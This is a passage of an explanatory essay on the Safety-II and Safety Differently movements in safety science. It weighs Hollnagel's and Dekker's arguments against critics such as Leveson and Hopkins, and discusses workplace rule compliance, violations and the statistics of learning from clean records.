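# Safety-II, Safety Differently and the dispute over following safety procedures

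## The two movements and the view of safety they oppose

Safety-II and Safety Differently are two linked movements in safety science, the study of accidents and how to prevent them. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish professor who has worked on nuclear power, aviation and hospitals, founded Safety-II. Sidney Dekker, a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane who has also flown the Boeing 737 as an airline pilot, founded Safety Differently. Both hold that people keep dangerous work safe largely by adjusting what they do to the conditions they meet. They argue that the usual approach to managing safety, writing procedures and enforcing them, overlooks these adjustments and sometimes prevents them. Critics reply that the movements caricature existing practice and have little evidence behind them. The practical question is how much weight a written safety rule should carry when the people doing the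 work think they have good reason to depart from it.

### What a procedure is for

A safety procedure is a written instruction for doing a hazardous task, such as the order in which to close a set of valves or the checks a crew makes before take-off. A technician who services a pump twice a year can follow the procedure instead of remembering the steps or working them out again. Procedures also help people coordinate, because each person can predict what the others will do next. Dekker (2014) mostly attacks safety bureaucracy in *Employees*, but he accepts that rules save effort, make clear who is responsible for what, and make work more predictable.

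Managers also use procedures for control. Dekker, in the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), traces this use to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer whose "scientific management" of the 1910s sought the single most efficient way to do each task. Planners decided how to do the work, and workers followed their instructions. Under this system, a worker who departs from the method has committed a violation, a knowing breach of a written rule, and the manager naturally responds with a reminder, a sanction or a new rule written by someone else.

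Finally, procedures help firms meet the need to show regulators, insurers and increasingly one another that they manage safety in an orderly way. Dekker cites a count of companies with occupational safety and health certificates across 116 countries, which rose from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009, and he links the general growth of safety paperwork partly to outsourcing. A client who cannot watch a subcontractor's crew at work can at least inspect its documents. These purposes can conflict, as when a document that satisfies an auditor is too long for anyone to use on the job.

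### How rule-breaking came to count as a cause

Once a procedure records the right way to do a job, any departure from it looks like an explanation when the job goes wrong. H. W. Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance, gave this idea its best-known form in a 1931 book on industrial accidents. He pictured an injury as the last of five falling dominoes: social environment and ancestry, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. The engineer's job was to remove the middle domino. Heinrich blamed workers' unsafe acts for 88% of industrial accidents. Researchers have repeatedly shown that figure to be false, according to Dekker's history for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety. Heinrich's own position was less rigid than the domino model, though. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, quotes him conceding that a worker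 may break a safety rule without an accident following.

A rival tradition emerged early. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones reported that American military pilots of every skill level made errors with cockpit controls, and concluded that better equipment design could prevent a large share of the accidents attributed to pilot error. By the late 1980s the British psychologist James Reason was developing his Swiss cheese model, in which an organisation's defences are slices with holes in them and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes come from unsafe acts at the front line and from what Reason called latent conditions, such as a management decision that may have caused no harm for years.

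By the 1990s, few specialists still thought that worker carelessness fully explained accidents, but the habit of blaming workers persisted in practice. Mascini (2005) writes that when investigators find that rule-breaking contributed to an accident, they almost automatically call for more inspections and heavier sanctions. One of his cases is an explosion that the official inquiry attributed mainly to illegal storage containers and trade in illegal fireworks. In that case, the broken rules do seem to have been worth enforcing.

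### From "human error" to Safety-II

The movements grew out of an argument about the phrase "human error". *The ‘new view’ of human error* (Le Coze, 2022) traces its origins to cognitive systems engineering, a school that Jens Rasmussen, Hollnagel and David Woods built up in the 1980s and 1990s to study how people and complex machines work together. *The Emperor’s New Clothes* (Hollnagel and Amalberti, 2001) proposed that researchers drop the term "human error" and instead study performance variability, the differences in how people do the same task as they adjust to time, resources and circumstances. Unlike "error", "variability" leaves open whether an adjustment helped or hurt.

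Dekker turned the academic argument into something investigators could use. In the early 2000s he contrasted an "old view", in which error explains an accident, with a "new view", in which error itself needs explaining. Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007) wrote that investigators should ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time, since the same actions may make sense to the next crew. Dekker (2012), in *Global Concept*, called the old view "the bad apple theory", because its holders assume that a workplace would be safe without a few unreliable people.

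A second strand came from resilience engineering, a research programme that took shape in a 2006 book edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson. Resilience is a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it keeps operating. Leveson later became the sharpest critic of how Hollnagel developed the idea. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, took up resilience engineering in a 2009 white paper. Its second white paper, *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), which Hollnagel co-wrote, gave the movement its vocabulary. Hollnagel's book *Safety-I and Safety-II* followed in 2014.

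Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. On this view, according to the white paper, people are mainly a liability, and safety managers "find and fix", which means they look for a failure, trace its cause, and then remove the cause or put a barrier in its way. The white paper also attributes to Safety-I the assumptions that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart into components and that each component, human beings included, either works or fails. EUROCONTROL dates this outlook to roughly 1965–1985, when traffic was lighter and equipment simpler, and considers it inadequate for modern air traffic control, where the system changes before anyone can fully describe it.

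Safety-II, the alternative, defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. The airline industry counted about 37.5 million flights in 2012 and 75 accidents, 15 of them fatal. Investigators study the accidents in great detail, but hardly anyone studies the other flights. Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that those flights went well because pilots, controllers and engineers kept adjusting their work, which makes people a resource the system cannot do without. An investigator taking this approach first finds out how the job usually succeeds, then asks what was different on the day it failed. The next section discusses whether the adjustments deserve that much credit.

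The new definition also changes what a safety department can measure. If safety is the absence of accidents, the department has nothing to count in a year without any, and its manager will struggle to show that the budget achieved anything. Under Safety-II the manager can count successes, which is attractive, but somebody has to decide what qualifies as a success.

The whole debate also uses the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is the task as rule-writers and managers picture it, under normal conditions and with everything needed available. Work-as-done is the task as people carry it out, with a colleague off sick, a part missing or a queue building up. In Hollnagel's account, Safety-I tries to make work-as-done match work-as-imagined through planning, training and enforcement. Safety-II treats the difference between them as information about the job. Dekker likewise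 expects some gap always to remain, and wants organisations to monitor it and understand the reasons for it before trying to close it.

The white paper is more moderate than its central contrast suggests. It presents the two views as complementary, says that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods, and recommends keeping many existing practices. *What Safety-II Isn't*, an essay on the Safety Differently movement's own website, says the most common misunderstanding is that Safety-II looks only at success, when it is supposed to cover every outcome from routine work to disaster. EUROCONTROL's *What Next*, a set of slides from October 2013, includes "Prove that it works and is worth it" in the promoters' list of next steps.

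### Safety Differently

According to *What is Safety Differently?*, an introduction to the movement by the training organisation NASP, Dekker coined the name in 2012. He published a book under that title in 2015. He has said the movement began with a complaint from practitioners. The trade magazine SHP reports that he told an audience of safety professionals they had come to him with "rules coming out of our ears", too many for anyone to read before starting work, while their safety record had stopped improving. His motto in reply was that people are the solution, not the problem.

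The movement therefore has a different target from Hollnagel's. Hollnagel offers a theory of why work succeeds, with definitions and a method of analysis, while Dekker attacks a way of running organisations. He objects to the paperwork, to equating safety with the injury count, and to treating workers as a hazard that managers must control. One of his examples is an Australian wildlife surveyor who had to wear a hard hat in treeless fields, along with long sleeves, steel-capped boots and safety glasses. Dekker points out that in that climate the protective clothing may itself cause heat stroke. A Safety-II analyst might study how the surveyor copes, whereas Dekker would want to know who imposed the rule and whom it protects, and would probably get rid of it.

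The two movements differ more in emphasis than in doctrine, and their founders still collaborate. Hollnagel and Dekker wrote *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) together. Supporters and critics use "New View", a label first applied to human error, for Safety-II, Safety Differently and related schools. These include Human and Organizational Performance, which started in the American nuclear industry. Hollnagel does not accept the label for Safety-II, but it is still the most convenient name for what the schools have in common.

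### The critics

For some years hardly anyone argued back. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observed that the debate between Safety-I and Safety-II had only one party, because Hollnagel had invented the name "Safety-I" for other people's work and those people rarely used it. Three critics now matter most:

- Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, denies that engineers practise anything like Safety-I: Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls it a straw man and Safety-II "a giant step backward", and proposes Safety-III, which designs the whole system to keep hazards under control.
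- Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial disasters, argues that the people who make the final decisions in hazardous work need rules to guide them, as Hopkins, in *Risk-management and rule-compliance*, puts it, because general advice to manage risk tells them very little.
- Dominic Cooper, a safety consultant, surveyed the New View schools together, and Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, found no peer-reviewed evidence that any of them improves safety.

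The movements' critics also disagree with each other. Hopkins defends Reason's Swiss cheese model against both Dekker and Leveson, and accuses Leveson of the same straw-man tactics that she finds in Hollnagel.

### Three claims under one name

Much of the quarrel becomes easier to follow once one separates three claims that the participants often make in a single breath:

1. Everyday variability in how people work is what makes things go right.
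2. Regimes that insist on strict compliance breed workarounds, informal ways of getting a task done when the prescribed way is slow, blocked or unsuited to the situation.
3. Organisations should therefore loosen their rules.

The claim about variability describes how work succeeds. Even in Hollnagel's version, it does not mean that every adjustment is good, since the white paper says that the same variability also produces failures. The claim about workarounds is about how organisations behave, and it could be true even if variability did more harm than good. A firm whose staff cannot follow its rules and still finish the job has a problem on either theory.

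The recommendation to loosen the rules does not follow from the claims that variability creates safety and that compliance regimes breed workarounds alone. It also assumes that people with more latitude will mostly use it well, including in the rare situations where a mistake kills someone, and that loosening works better than other remedies, such as rewriting the bad rule or fixing the equipment that makes it impractical. A reader can accept both claims and still want certain rules to stay as strict as they are.

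The founders do not always distinguish between the claims. EUROCONTROL states in one place that managers cannot achieve safety by constraining normal work, and in another that constraint should be used alongside other methods, which is a much weaker position. In the foreword to a follow-up white paper, EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking for Safety*, Jean-Marc Flon, an operations chief at Paris Charles de Gaulle, writes that rigid regulation destroys the capacity to adapt, but that organisations must still define clearly what is acceptable and what is not. Dekker accepted in 2012 that compliance can work well where the job is fully known, has one best method and is closed to outside disturbance, though he thought very few jobs met those conditions. In 2014 he called for a balance between bureaucratic control and workers' own management of safety.

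One of Dekker's own examples fits his diagnosis better than his remedy. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, executives celebrated seven years without a lost-time injury just before the largest oil spill in American history. The company punished people for carrying coffee without a lid, yet it had no prescribed way to conduct a critical pressure test on the well. Dekker uses the example to criticise organisations that fuss over small, countable things, but it equally shows that somebody should have written a procedure for the test.

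## Does everyday variability create safety?

Hollnagel's claim that everyday adjustments keep work safe rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Work is underspecified. No procedure can describe all the conditions in which people will have to do the job.
2. People therefore have to adjust what they do. Because they are short of time, information and materials, their adjustments are approximate.
3. These approximate adjustments produce successes and failures alike, so success and failure have the same origin.
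4. Constraining variability to prevent failures therefore also removes what makes work succeed.

Hollnagel (2017) presented nearly the same sequence in slides on clinical work, which open with people walking through a crowd. They rarely collide because each keeps adjusting to what the others do or seem about to do. Nobody could write a procedure for crossing a busy station, and anyone who tried to cross it in a straight line at a fixed speed would soon hit somebody.

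### Why people adjust, and how adjustments combine

Hospitals provide good evidence that staff cannot simply follow every written procedure. Hollnagel cites a count of about 75 guidelines and policies that apply to emergency surgery on a broken hip, and a 390-page British government guideline on protecting children. In their 2015 healthcare version of the EUROCONTROL white paper, which has the same title, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite add that some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force. An emergency doctor who worked through a fifty-page asthma guideline for every asthma patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

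Strictly speaking, these examples show too much specification rather than too little, but either way staff have to choose. Hollnagel has a deeper reason for thinking work is underspecified. He calls some systems intractable because nobody fully understands how they function and any description of them is out of date by the time it is finished.

Hollnagel calls the compromise behind most adjustments the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People must divide limited time and effort between preparing a task and doing it. A nurse who checks every drug chart twice will give the last patient's medicine late, while one who glances at each chart will finish on time but occasionally miss something. Most nurses settle somewhere in between, depending on how busy the ward is. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), an interview on an American patient-safety website, Hollnagel points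 out that thoroughness can also improve efficiency, since time spent thinking now makes later work quicker.

In the same interview, Hollnagel gives one of his few concrete examples of an adjustment. Nurses in Australia had to take equipment and computers on trolleys everywhere they went, but they could not wheel the trolleys into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found ways around the requirement. Insisting on the trolleys would have achieved nothing. He wanted managers to find out what the nurses did instead and make it easier.

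An adjustment that is harmless alone can also contribute to an accident when it combines with other people's adjustments. Hollnagel calls this coupled performance variability. Leveson, his main critic, describes a case that illustrates this well in a 2026 paper on healthcare. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and no harm had followed, but this type of surgery was new to the hospital and the patient needed the drug. Before the operation, the doctor and the nurse had their usual conversation, which did not cover the drug because it had never needed to. The electronic record did not specify who should give the drug, and everyone thought somebody else had given it. Each person behaved normally, and investigators worked out how their actions had combined only after a third occurrence.

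Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to analyse such combinations. The analyst lists the functions a piece of work depends on, describes how the performance of each varies, and looks for connections through which the variations could reinforce one another. In the hospital case, the handover, the record and the nurse's routine would be three such functions.

### One failure in 10,000

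The best-known illustration in EUROCONTROL's white paper is a large green area with a thin red line in it. For a system in which one event in 10,000 fails, the line represents the failure and the green area represents the other 9,999 events. Hollnagel and his co-authors use it to repeat their point about flights, that safety specialists study the failures and largely ignore everything else.

As a point about attention, this is fair. The successes are plentiful and nobody has to get hurt to produce them. But the authors also draw a conclusion about causes, which is that the 9,999 events went right because people adjusted, and the ratio cannot show that. At least two quite different stories fit the same numbers:

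- A hazard arises in 100 of the 10,000 jobs, and the workers' quick thinking prevents harm in 99 of them. Adjustment is then doing nearly all the safety work, although the other 9,900 jobs would have gone well whatever anybody did.
- Workers skip a step in 500 of the jobs, and the one failure is among those 500. The failure rate is then 1 in 500 when people depart from the procedure and zero in the 9,500 jobs where they follow it.

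One failure is not enough to prove the less favorable explanation. To choose between the two explanations, an investigator would need to know which jobs involved an adjustment and what would have happened without it. Hollnagel and his co-authors make no such comparison in the white paper.

The EUROCONTROL white paper's main real-world example, the airline flights of 2012, has a further problem. Two years after the white paper, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite listed aviation with mining and manufacturing among the well-engineered systems in which "the need for adjustments will be small". If the need is small, adjustments can hardly explain the safety of most of the 37.5 million flights. A defender might answer that EUROCONTROL was writing about air traffic control, which is less regular than flying an aircraft, and Hollnagel does separate the two in the PSNet interview. That would support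 the claim about controllers but not the use of the statistic, which counts flights.

Leveson has a rival explanation for aviation's safety record. Engineers analyse hazards before an aircraft flies, authorities certify the design and license the crew, and airlines collect reports of trouble in operation, so that each activity backs up the rest. Flexible people also contribute to safety in this account, but what they can do depends on the design. Operators can rescue a situation only if they can see in time that something is wrong and have some means of acting on it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, flooding knocked out electrical equipment in the basement. The operators lost their instruments and could not act effectively, however well trained and adaptable they were.

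Adjustment matters more in hospitals, since staff often cannot postpone treatment until conditions improve, but failure there is not rare. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite estimate that it affects between a few per cent and 10% of hospital patients, depending on how failures are counted. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, a review of Safety-II methods in healthcare, gives a range of 3 to 16% for patients harmed by their care. Hospitals therefore have many failures to study, although the same review notes that staff under-report them, partly for fear of blame. The white papers combine the argument that failures are too rare to learn from, which works best in aviation, with the argument that adjustments keep work going, which works best in hospitals, as though both applied equally everywhere.

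### What "goes right" means

Leveson's most basic objection is to Safety-II's definition of safety. In 2020 Leveson complained that Hollnagel never explains what the "things" that go right are, or what counts as "right". A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the surrounding area. Meeting the quota counts as something going right, but producing more may well increase the pollution. In the 2026 paper, Leveson adds that things also go right when patients enjoy their hospital meals, or when profits rise after the hospital cuts its staff.

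Defining the terms more precisely does not help much. Hollnagel wrote in 2014 that things going right should matter more than things not going wrong. Leveson replaces "going right" with "no adverse event" and "going wrong" with "an adverse event", which produces the empty statement that avoiding adverse events matters more than avoiding adverse events. A looser meaning of "right" gives the statement content but makes it alarming, because a flight being on time would then matter more than it not crashing.

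Engineers avoid the problem by naming the losses they want to prevent, and then the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. Leveson separates what a system must achieve from the constraints on how it may do so. A chemical plant, for example, must make a certain weight of ethylene a day without explosions, pollution or injuries to its staff. Adding up everything that "went right" mixes the production target with the constraints.

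Some of Leveson's criticism reads Hollnagel ungenerously. EUROCONTROL's fuller definition refers to "intended and acceptable outcomes", and a plant that poisons its neighbours has not produced an acceptable outcome. But before anyone can count the acceptable outcomes, someone has to list the unacceptable ones, and that list is much the same as the list of losses that a conventional safety engineer starts from.

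The measurement problem is harder to get around. Hollnagel writes safety as a sum:

$$\text{Safety} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\text{acceptable outcome})_i$$

He adds that a system is safer the more acceptable outcomes it has. If one hospital performs 10,000 operations with one serious failure and another performs 20,000 with ten, they have 9,999 and 19,990 acceptable outcomes. By his measure the second hospital is about twice as safe, although its patients face five times the risk of a serious failure.

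Dividing by the number of operations corrects the ranking, giving 99.99% for the first hospital and 99.95% for the second. But these figures are the failure rates subtracted from 100%, so they add nothing to what Safety-I already counted. The new measure would differ only if "acceptable" covered whether the work achieved its purpose as well as whether anyone got hurt. EUROCONTROL leans towards this broader meaning and presents it as an advantage because it removes the possible conflict between safety and productivity. However, it removes the conflict only from the statistics, since the chemical plant still has to decide whether to slow down.

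All this counts heavily against Safety-II as a definition of safety or a target for managers, but much less against the four-step argument, which is about how work succeeds and could be correct under any sensible definition of success.

### Whether anyone practises Safety-I

Leveson also denies that Safety-I exists as Hollnagel describes it. He calls it reactive, and she answers that no industry has ever practised purely reactive safety. Hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an infection. Aircraft designers use male and female connectors so that a mechanic cannot join the wrong wires. Engineers do not see people mainly as a hazard, either. They keep people in automated systems because people can handle events that nobody planned for, and they usually count on operators not to follow a procedure blindly when it has become unsafe.

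The white paper itself partly supports her. EUROCONTROL's summary table describes Safety-I as responding when something happens "or is categorised as an unacceptable risk", and elsewhere the paper cites an international aviation definition of safety that includes continuous hazard identification. An organisation that looks for risks before anything has happened is doing more than reacting.

Still, Leveson's denial is broader than her evidence supports. In 2020 she made an exception for a few organisations with unsophisticated methods. In 2026 she wrote that workplace safety, one of the less successful fields, has concentrated on workers' behaviour instead of the design of the system, and that healthcare uses few formal methods for anticipating harm. Safety-II and Safety Differently find most of their audience in these two fields, and their supporters there do seem to be describing real practices.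 According to *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, hospital reviews still tend to trace an event backwards until they reach a failure or deviation that somebody can correct.

Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, probably offers the best way to reconcile the two accounts. She argues that people should not dismiss Safety-I merely because the strategies managers adopt in its name often stray from its original systems thinking. On that reading, Hollnagel describes a common kind of bad practice and mistakes it for the theory of a whole field. Even admirers of Safety-II such as Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, call its contrast with Safety-I rhetorical and contested, though they credit the contrast with helping practitioners see safety differently.

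Hollnagel could be right that people keep work safe by adjusting it even if Safety-I did not exist and every engineer had always agreed with him. He would, however, lose most of his claim to have discovered something new.

### What a clean record can prove

Learning from success is the most practical of Hollnagel's recommendations, but Leveson considers it dangerous. She thinks most major accidents result from the overconfidence that success brings. When people skip a step to save time and nothing bad happens, they conclude that the step was unnecessary. The risk may not have changed, but they then take less care, which increases it.

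One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Operators used it hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The machine had a design flaw that caused harm only after the operators' way of working had changed. Every earlier treatment was recorded as a success, and none revealed the flaw.

Hollnagel and his co-authors know about this danger. In both white papers they warn against confirmation bias, tell organisations to remain sensitive to the possibility of failure, and acknowledge that short-cuts can accumulate into an accident. But a manager can't tell from these warnings how much reassurance to take from a good year. Aven (2022) notes in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on the competing approaches contains little about risk, and a little arithmetic would help here.

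Suppose a task has the same probability $p$ of failing each time, and that one run does not affect the next. The probability of $n$ runs in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure could still be about 0.3%, or one in 333, at 95% confidence. A task that succeeds 99.7% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 1,000 times in a row ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). So the clean record is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

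Suppose maintenance crews adopt a workaround that skips a check, and skipping it causes an accident once in every 500 times on average. A crew that has skipped it 1,000 times still has a 13.5% chance of having seen no accident ($0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135$). About one crew in seven would therefore have no accidents on its record and would sincerely believe that the check is a waste of time. A manager looking for good practice might well choose to study these crews.

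Showing that a failure rate is below the white paper's one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Showing that it is below one in 500,000, roughly the accident rate per flight in 2012, takes 1.5 million. The world's airlines made that many flights about every fifteen days, but a pilot making 500 flights a year would need 3,000 years. So although a whole industry can learn from its record how safe it is, a crew, a ward or a single plant usually cannot, at least for the accidents that matter most.

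Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that conditions stay the same. Three hundred uneventful treatments on the Therac-25 would have ruled out failure rates above 1%, but only while operators kept using the machine the same way. In the hospital case, the nurse's long record without the drug came from operations that did not require it.

Studying ordinary work is still useful. The rule of three applies when the observer records only whether each run ended in failure. An observer can also record warning signs, such as how often a pump needs a second attempt to start or how often two staff give conflicting answers about who checks a dose. If one of these signs appears in 5% of jobs, 1,000 observations will contain around fifty examples, enough to estimate its frequency to within about one and a half percentage points. This is a strength of Hollnagel's approach. Leveson gives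 it too little credit when she writes that she cannot see why investigators would study how things usually go right, since investigators in her own drug case would have needed to know how the handover usually went.

However, the observer has to know which signs are worth recording. The frequency of slow pump starts is relevant to safety only if slow starts are connected with a loss, and people find such connections by analysing hazards or investigating accidents. The white papers' advice to choose events for study by frequency rather than severity therefore looks too strong. Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that frequent events are easier to understand and change, and that small improvements add up. They may be right about minor injuries and delays. But when EUROCONTROL calls it a safe bet that whatever goes wrong has gone right many times before, it makes an exception for major disasters,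 which are the events people most want a safety department to prevent.

### Does constraint remove success as well?

The claim that success and failure have the same origin is harder to assess, partly because it is stated so broadly. The white paper states in a table that "things basically happen in the same way, regardless of the outcome." Leveson takes this literally and finds it baffling. A car stops in time because the driver pressed the brake, and it hits something because the driver did not, so the two outcomes did not happen in the same way. She also points out that asking what did not go right is the same as asking what went wrong.

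Hollnagel probably means something narrower. In the PSNet interview he quotes Woods's remark that failures are "the flip side of successes", and explains that people who end up in an accident were doing what seemed right to them with the time and information they had. Read this way, the claim is a sensible warning to investigators who expect bad outcomes to come from unusual behaviour. It fits the nurse and the missing drug very well, but the Therac-25 only in part, because the flaw in its design didn't come from an ordinary human adjustment. Both white papers accept that some adverse outcomes result from plain failures and malfunctions.

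The conclusion does not follow. EUROCONTROL states that trying to achieve safety by constraining variability will inevitably affect the desired outcomes as well, and will "therefore be counterproductive". Even if every constraint interferes with some good work, a constraint that prevented one death and delayed work by ten minutes would still be worth imposing. A constraint is counterproductive only if its harm exceeds its benefit, and the earlier steps don't show that.

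The argument also treats variability as a single quantity that managers can only increase or reduce. A nurse may change the order of the ward round, spend longer with a frightened patient and skip an identity check before giving a drug. All three are adjustments, and a hospital can forbid the last while allowing the other two. Hollnagel's own tools rely on this kind of selective control. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite describe FRAM as a way to find both variability that analysts should dampen and variability they should amplify. Hollnagel's slides include a questionnaire for assessing how well an organisation can adapt, and a hospital's version has an item on whether staff follow defined thresholds, actions and "stopping rules". Leveson agrees that most variation is harmless or useful but insists that some behaviour needs firm limits, such as the rule that pilots lock the cockpit door.

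Defenders usually reply to Leveson that Safety-II is meant to complement Safety-I, and both white papers support this. The reply has irritated Leveson, who complained that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking successful practices and then suggests continuing them. Defenders also seem not to notice that the reply conflicts with the claim that constraint is counterproductive in general. That claim cannot be right if familiar methods are still suitable for the majority of adverse events, as the white papers accept.

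The moderate programme has more substance than Leveson allows. She writes that the Safety-II literature mentions no way of anticipating events, but researchers have used FRAM for the kind of work she values. *Enhancing team process improvement* describes its use in checking patients' medicines at discharge from hospital, where it can show how practice differs from the protocol and when staff have to adapt. However, the evidence of benefit is thin. *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, a study in an emergency department, reports that few Safety-II studies have led to interventions that improve care, and considers FRAM less suitable for sprawling processes such as diagnosis. Cooper makes a similar but harsher complaint about the New View as a whole.

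The fourth step still supports asking why people skip a particular rule before tightening it. Perhaps the nurse skips the identity check out of habit, and enforcing it would take only a few seconds. Or perhaps skipping it is the only way to get the last patient's medicine there on time, and a nurse who has to do the check will make up the time elsewhere, possibly where a shortcut is more dangerous. A manager can't determine from Hollnagel's argument which of these is true, but the argument is a reason to go to the ward and find out.

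## Why strict compliance regimes produce workarounds

A manager who asks why people skip a rule may find that the rule itself is part of the reason. The New View's case against strict compliance describes a cycle with five steps:

1. Someone who does not do the job writes a rule for it.
2. On some days the rule conflicts with another rule, or with a goal such as finishing on time.
3. The people doing the job find a way around the conflict.
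4. Their managers do not notice, or they notice and say nothing because the work is getting done.
5. An accident happens, investigators find that someone broke the rule, and the organisation adds another rule, which brings new conflicts.

Reason (2008) gives an example from the railways in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. British Rail prohibited shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them. Shunters had to wait until everything had stopped. But some coupling shackles were too short to reach across when the buffers were fully extended, so shunters could connect those wagons only at the moment of impact, when the buffers were compressed. The rule addressed a real danger, as shunters died between the buffers every year in British Rail's last years. But with the equipment they had, shunters could not couple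 those wagons without breaking it.

Reason also explains why the last step makes the problem worse. After an accident, organisations usually amend a procedure to forbid an action that contributed to it. The range of permitted actions therefore shrinks over the years, while the actions needed to finish the job on time and within budget may stay the same. Eventually some jobs need an action that the rules forbid.

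### Violations and errors

A nurse who misreads a drug label makes an error, while one who knowingly skips an identity check commits a violation. Reason became interested in this distinction after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. *Bending the rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 1998) reports that seven human actions led directly to the accident, and that five of them were deliberate departures from written rules. Reason adds that the operators could not have carried out the test as planned without some of these departures, such as disconnecting the emergency cooling system.

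People break rules for different reasons, and Reason sorts violations accordingly:

- **Routine violations** are habitual short cuts, like the muddy track that walkers make across a park when the paved path takes the long way round. They flourish where the official method is clumsy and nobody reacts to a breach.
- **Situational violations** happen when people cannot get the job done under the rules in the conditions they face. The shunters' violations were of this kind.
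- **Optimising violations** serve a personal goal that has nothing to do with the task. A bored ship's officer, for instance, may steer close to another vessel to show off.

Reason also describes exceptional violations, which happen in rare emergencies. For example, a pipeline inspector sees a colleague collapse in a pit full of hydrogen sulphide, forgets the training to stay out and radio for help, jumps in and collapses too.

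The five-step cycle explains situational violations well but hardly explains optimising ones. It also explains some routine violations, because a situational violation can become a habit. A shunter who has learned to couple wagons on the move may find it quicker and start doing it even when the shackles are good.

Many violations do no harm by themselves, but they make a later error more dangerous. For example, a shunter working between moving wagons is safe until he stumbles. *When good workers ignore the rules*, a Canadian report, cites research in which workers who deliberately departed from procedures were two to three times as likely to make unintentional errors. The link may not be causal, since a worker in a hurry is likely to cut corners and make mistakes. According to the report, deliberate departures occurred in nearly half of day-to-day operations even in the most reliable organisations.

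Obeying a rule can also be fatal. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to the accommodation block, which lay in the path of the later fireball. Most of those who complied died, while a group of divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down towards the sea survived. Dekker cites Piper Alpha as evidence that compliance can harm safety. The case proves that this can happen but not how often, because emergencies in which everyone follows the procedure and is unharmed rarely receive well-known reports.

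### Two models of a safety rule

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two conflicting models of what a rule is. In the first, a rule is a limit that experts set in advance and managers impose. In the second, it is a pattern of behaviour that skilled workers develop through experience and adapt to each situation.

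| | Model 1: limits imposed from above | Model 2: patterns built up by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Specialists and managers, before the work starts | The people who do the work, continually |
| View of departures | Bad behaviour to suppress | Often a necessary adaptation |
| Strengths | Novices can follow the rules, auditors can check them, and everyone knows the consequences of a breach | Workers can deal with exceptions, and the rules improve as experience grows |
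| Weaknesses | Managers treat workers as robots, rarely revise a rule, and meet each exception by adding another | Outsiders and novices cannot see the rules, and the organisation neglects its own part in managing them |

Model 1 also suits what safety managers call golden rules, a few simple prohibitions for situations where a breach could have extreme consequences. A weakness of Model 2 that its supporters tend to overlook is that a skilled departure from a rule can look the same as an ignorant one. An experienced electrician who works alone may know exactly which cables are dead, but an apprentice who copies the habit may not. If nobody has written the rule down, a supervisor will struggle to tell who is adapting and who is guessing.

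Dekker drew a similar contrast in 2003. *The fog of work* (Hartley, Dainty and colleagues) summarises the "double bind" that he thinks model 1 creates. Workers have failed to adapt if they stick to a procedure when the situation calls for something else, but have broken the rules if they adapt and get it wrong. Dekker advised improving workers' judgement about when to adapt, rather than pressing harder for compliance.

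Hartley and colleagues looked at how people use rules in healthcare, construction and logistics. They held thirty interviews or focus groups in each industry, and an ethnographer, a researcher who learns about a group by spending time with it, spent 25 days in each organisation. They found both models in use everywhere. Top-down rules were more common in controlled environments, while organisations gave experienced workers more room to develop their own methods in changeable ones. Delivery drivers combined formal lifting training with tricks picked up from colleagues, and decided whether to ask a colleague for help with a heavy object based on how near and how busy that colleague was. So the models better describe two ways of treating a particular rule than two kinds of company. Hale and Borys want organisations to combine them.

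### The coke factory

In *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, Mascini (2005) studied a Dutch factory that made coke, the fuel used in steelmaking. About 270 people worked there among explosive gas and heavy machinery. The factory had spent a lot on safety, yet its accident rate stayed above average, and its managers wanted to know why. Mascini spent a month with the shifts in 1995 and returned in 1998 to survey 104 employees and interview 69.

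The staff followed most rules without hesitation and rated the importance of healthy and safe production at 4.6 out of 5 on average, higher than any of the other seven goals in the survey. They still broke rules regularly, and Mascini found three kinds of reason for this.

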